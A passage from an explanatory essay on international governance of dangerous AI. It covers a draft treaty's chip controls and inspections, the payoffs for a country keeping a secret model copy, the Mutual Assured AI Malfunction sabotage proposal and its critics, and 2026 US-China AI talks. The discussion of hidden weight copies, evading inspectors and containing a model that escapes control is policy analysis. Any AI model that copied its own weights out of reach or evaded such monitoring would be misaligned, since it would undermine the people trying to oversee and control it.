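The draft treaty uses most of these measures. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty, and could stop those countries from renting chips abroad. Joining would give a country access to chips under supervision. If a state still tried to build superintelligence, members could move from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. Many governments would refuse to sign a treaty that authorized others to bomb them, and a threat to attack a nuclear-armed country would be hard to believe.

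A country might also join, collect the benefits and keep a secret copy. Suppose that secret use is worth only 4, because the country can't sell access to foreigners. Subtracting 2 for the risk and adding 2 for the shared benefits gives the cheat +4, compared with +2 for an honest member. If getting caught leaves it at −1, honesty is the better choice only when the chance of getting caught is above 40%. The threat of attack lowers the payoff for a caught cheat to −6, which reduces that threshold to 20%.

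Inspectors would rarely have as much as a 40% chance of finding a drive in a safe, but they might well catch a country that ran the model on hundreds of chips for years. Inference monitoring would therefore make cheating less attractive, even if inspectors never found a dormant copy. A government might still keep a dormant copy in case the treaty collapsed, since storing it would cost almost nothing.

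Chip suppliers have the most influence over countries that can't make their own chips. China has a growing chip industry and could withstand a chip ban better than most, so it would have to help design the treaty. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China together could bring in nearly every other country. They estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

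The United States already uses its influence over chips for ordinary competition. In November 2026 it tightened controls to keep Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centers, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. A government that expects to lose access to chips anyway has less reason to give up a model to keep that access.

### Deterrence by sabotage

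Countries might also restrain one another without a treaty. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed close to building an AI system that it could use to dominate the others or might lose control of, its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project. They could secretly corrupt the training, attack the computers or, in the extreme case, bomb the data center. The threat is meant to deter every country from trying to build such a system.

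Critics doubt that countries would know when to act. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI development has no such clear line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that a rival's progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. A country might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

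The threat also has to be believable. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* questions whether sabotage could stop a rival's progress, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks whether leaders would dare to destroy a data center in peacetime. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learned to resist hacking and other sabotage, missiles would be the only option left, making each crisis much more dangerous.

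Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that powerful countries would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone proposed it, and that governments should try to make this situation more stable. Hendrycks and Khoja may be right about the threats, and clear warnings would be safer than surprise attacks.

MAIM has a more basic weakness as a means of deletion because it targets large training projects. A rival may be able to find and disrupt those, but once training ends, the developer can copy the weights to a drive on another continent before a missile strike. A developer that feared sabotage would also have a strong reason to keep secret backups in many places, so the threat might increase the number of hidden copies.

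### What the United States and China have agreed

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In Washington they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, which the White House now calls "super intelligence", and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other.

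Trump rejected a slowdown at the time, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also did not want to open up American AI to China because the United States was at least a year ahead, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. This position rules out limits on training, but it might be compatible with removing a leaked model that threatened both countries.

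After the Shenzhen meeting on November 19, Trump said the US and China needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. Chinese state news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as saying the countries should work together to keep AI under human control, as reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

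Neither government has publicly committed to deleting a model, helping the other delete one, or letting inspectors look for copies. They also disagree about where to negotiate. Xi has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, while the United States has rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*.

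The incident channel could help with deletion fairly soon, without a new treaty. The two governments could agree that the theft or leak of a dangerous model's weights counts as an incident, and decide in advance how quickly to report one and what to include. Barnett also suggests they tell each other where their main AI data centers are and what their newest models can do. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
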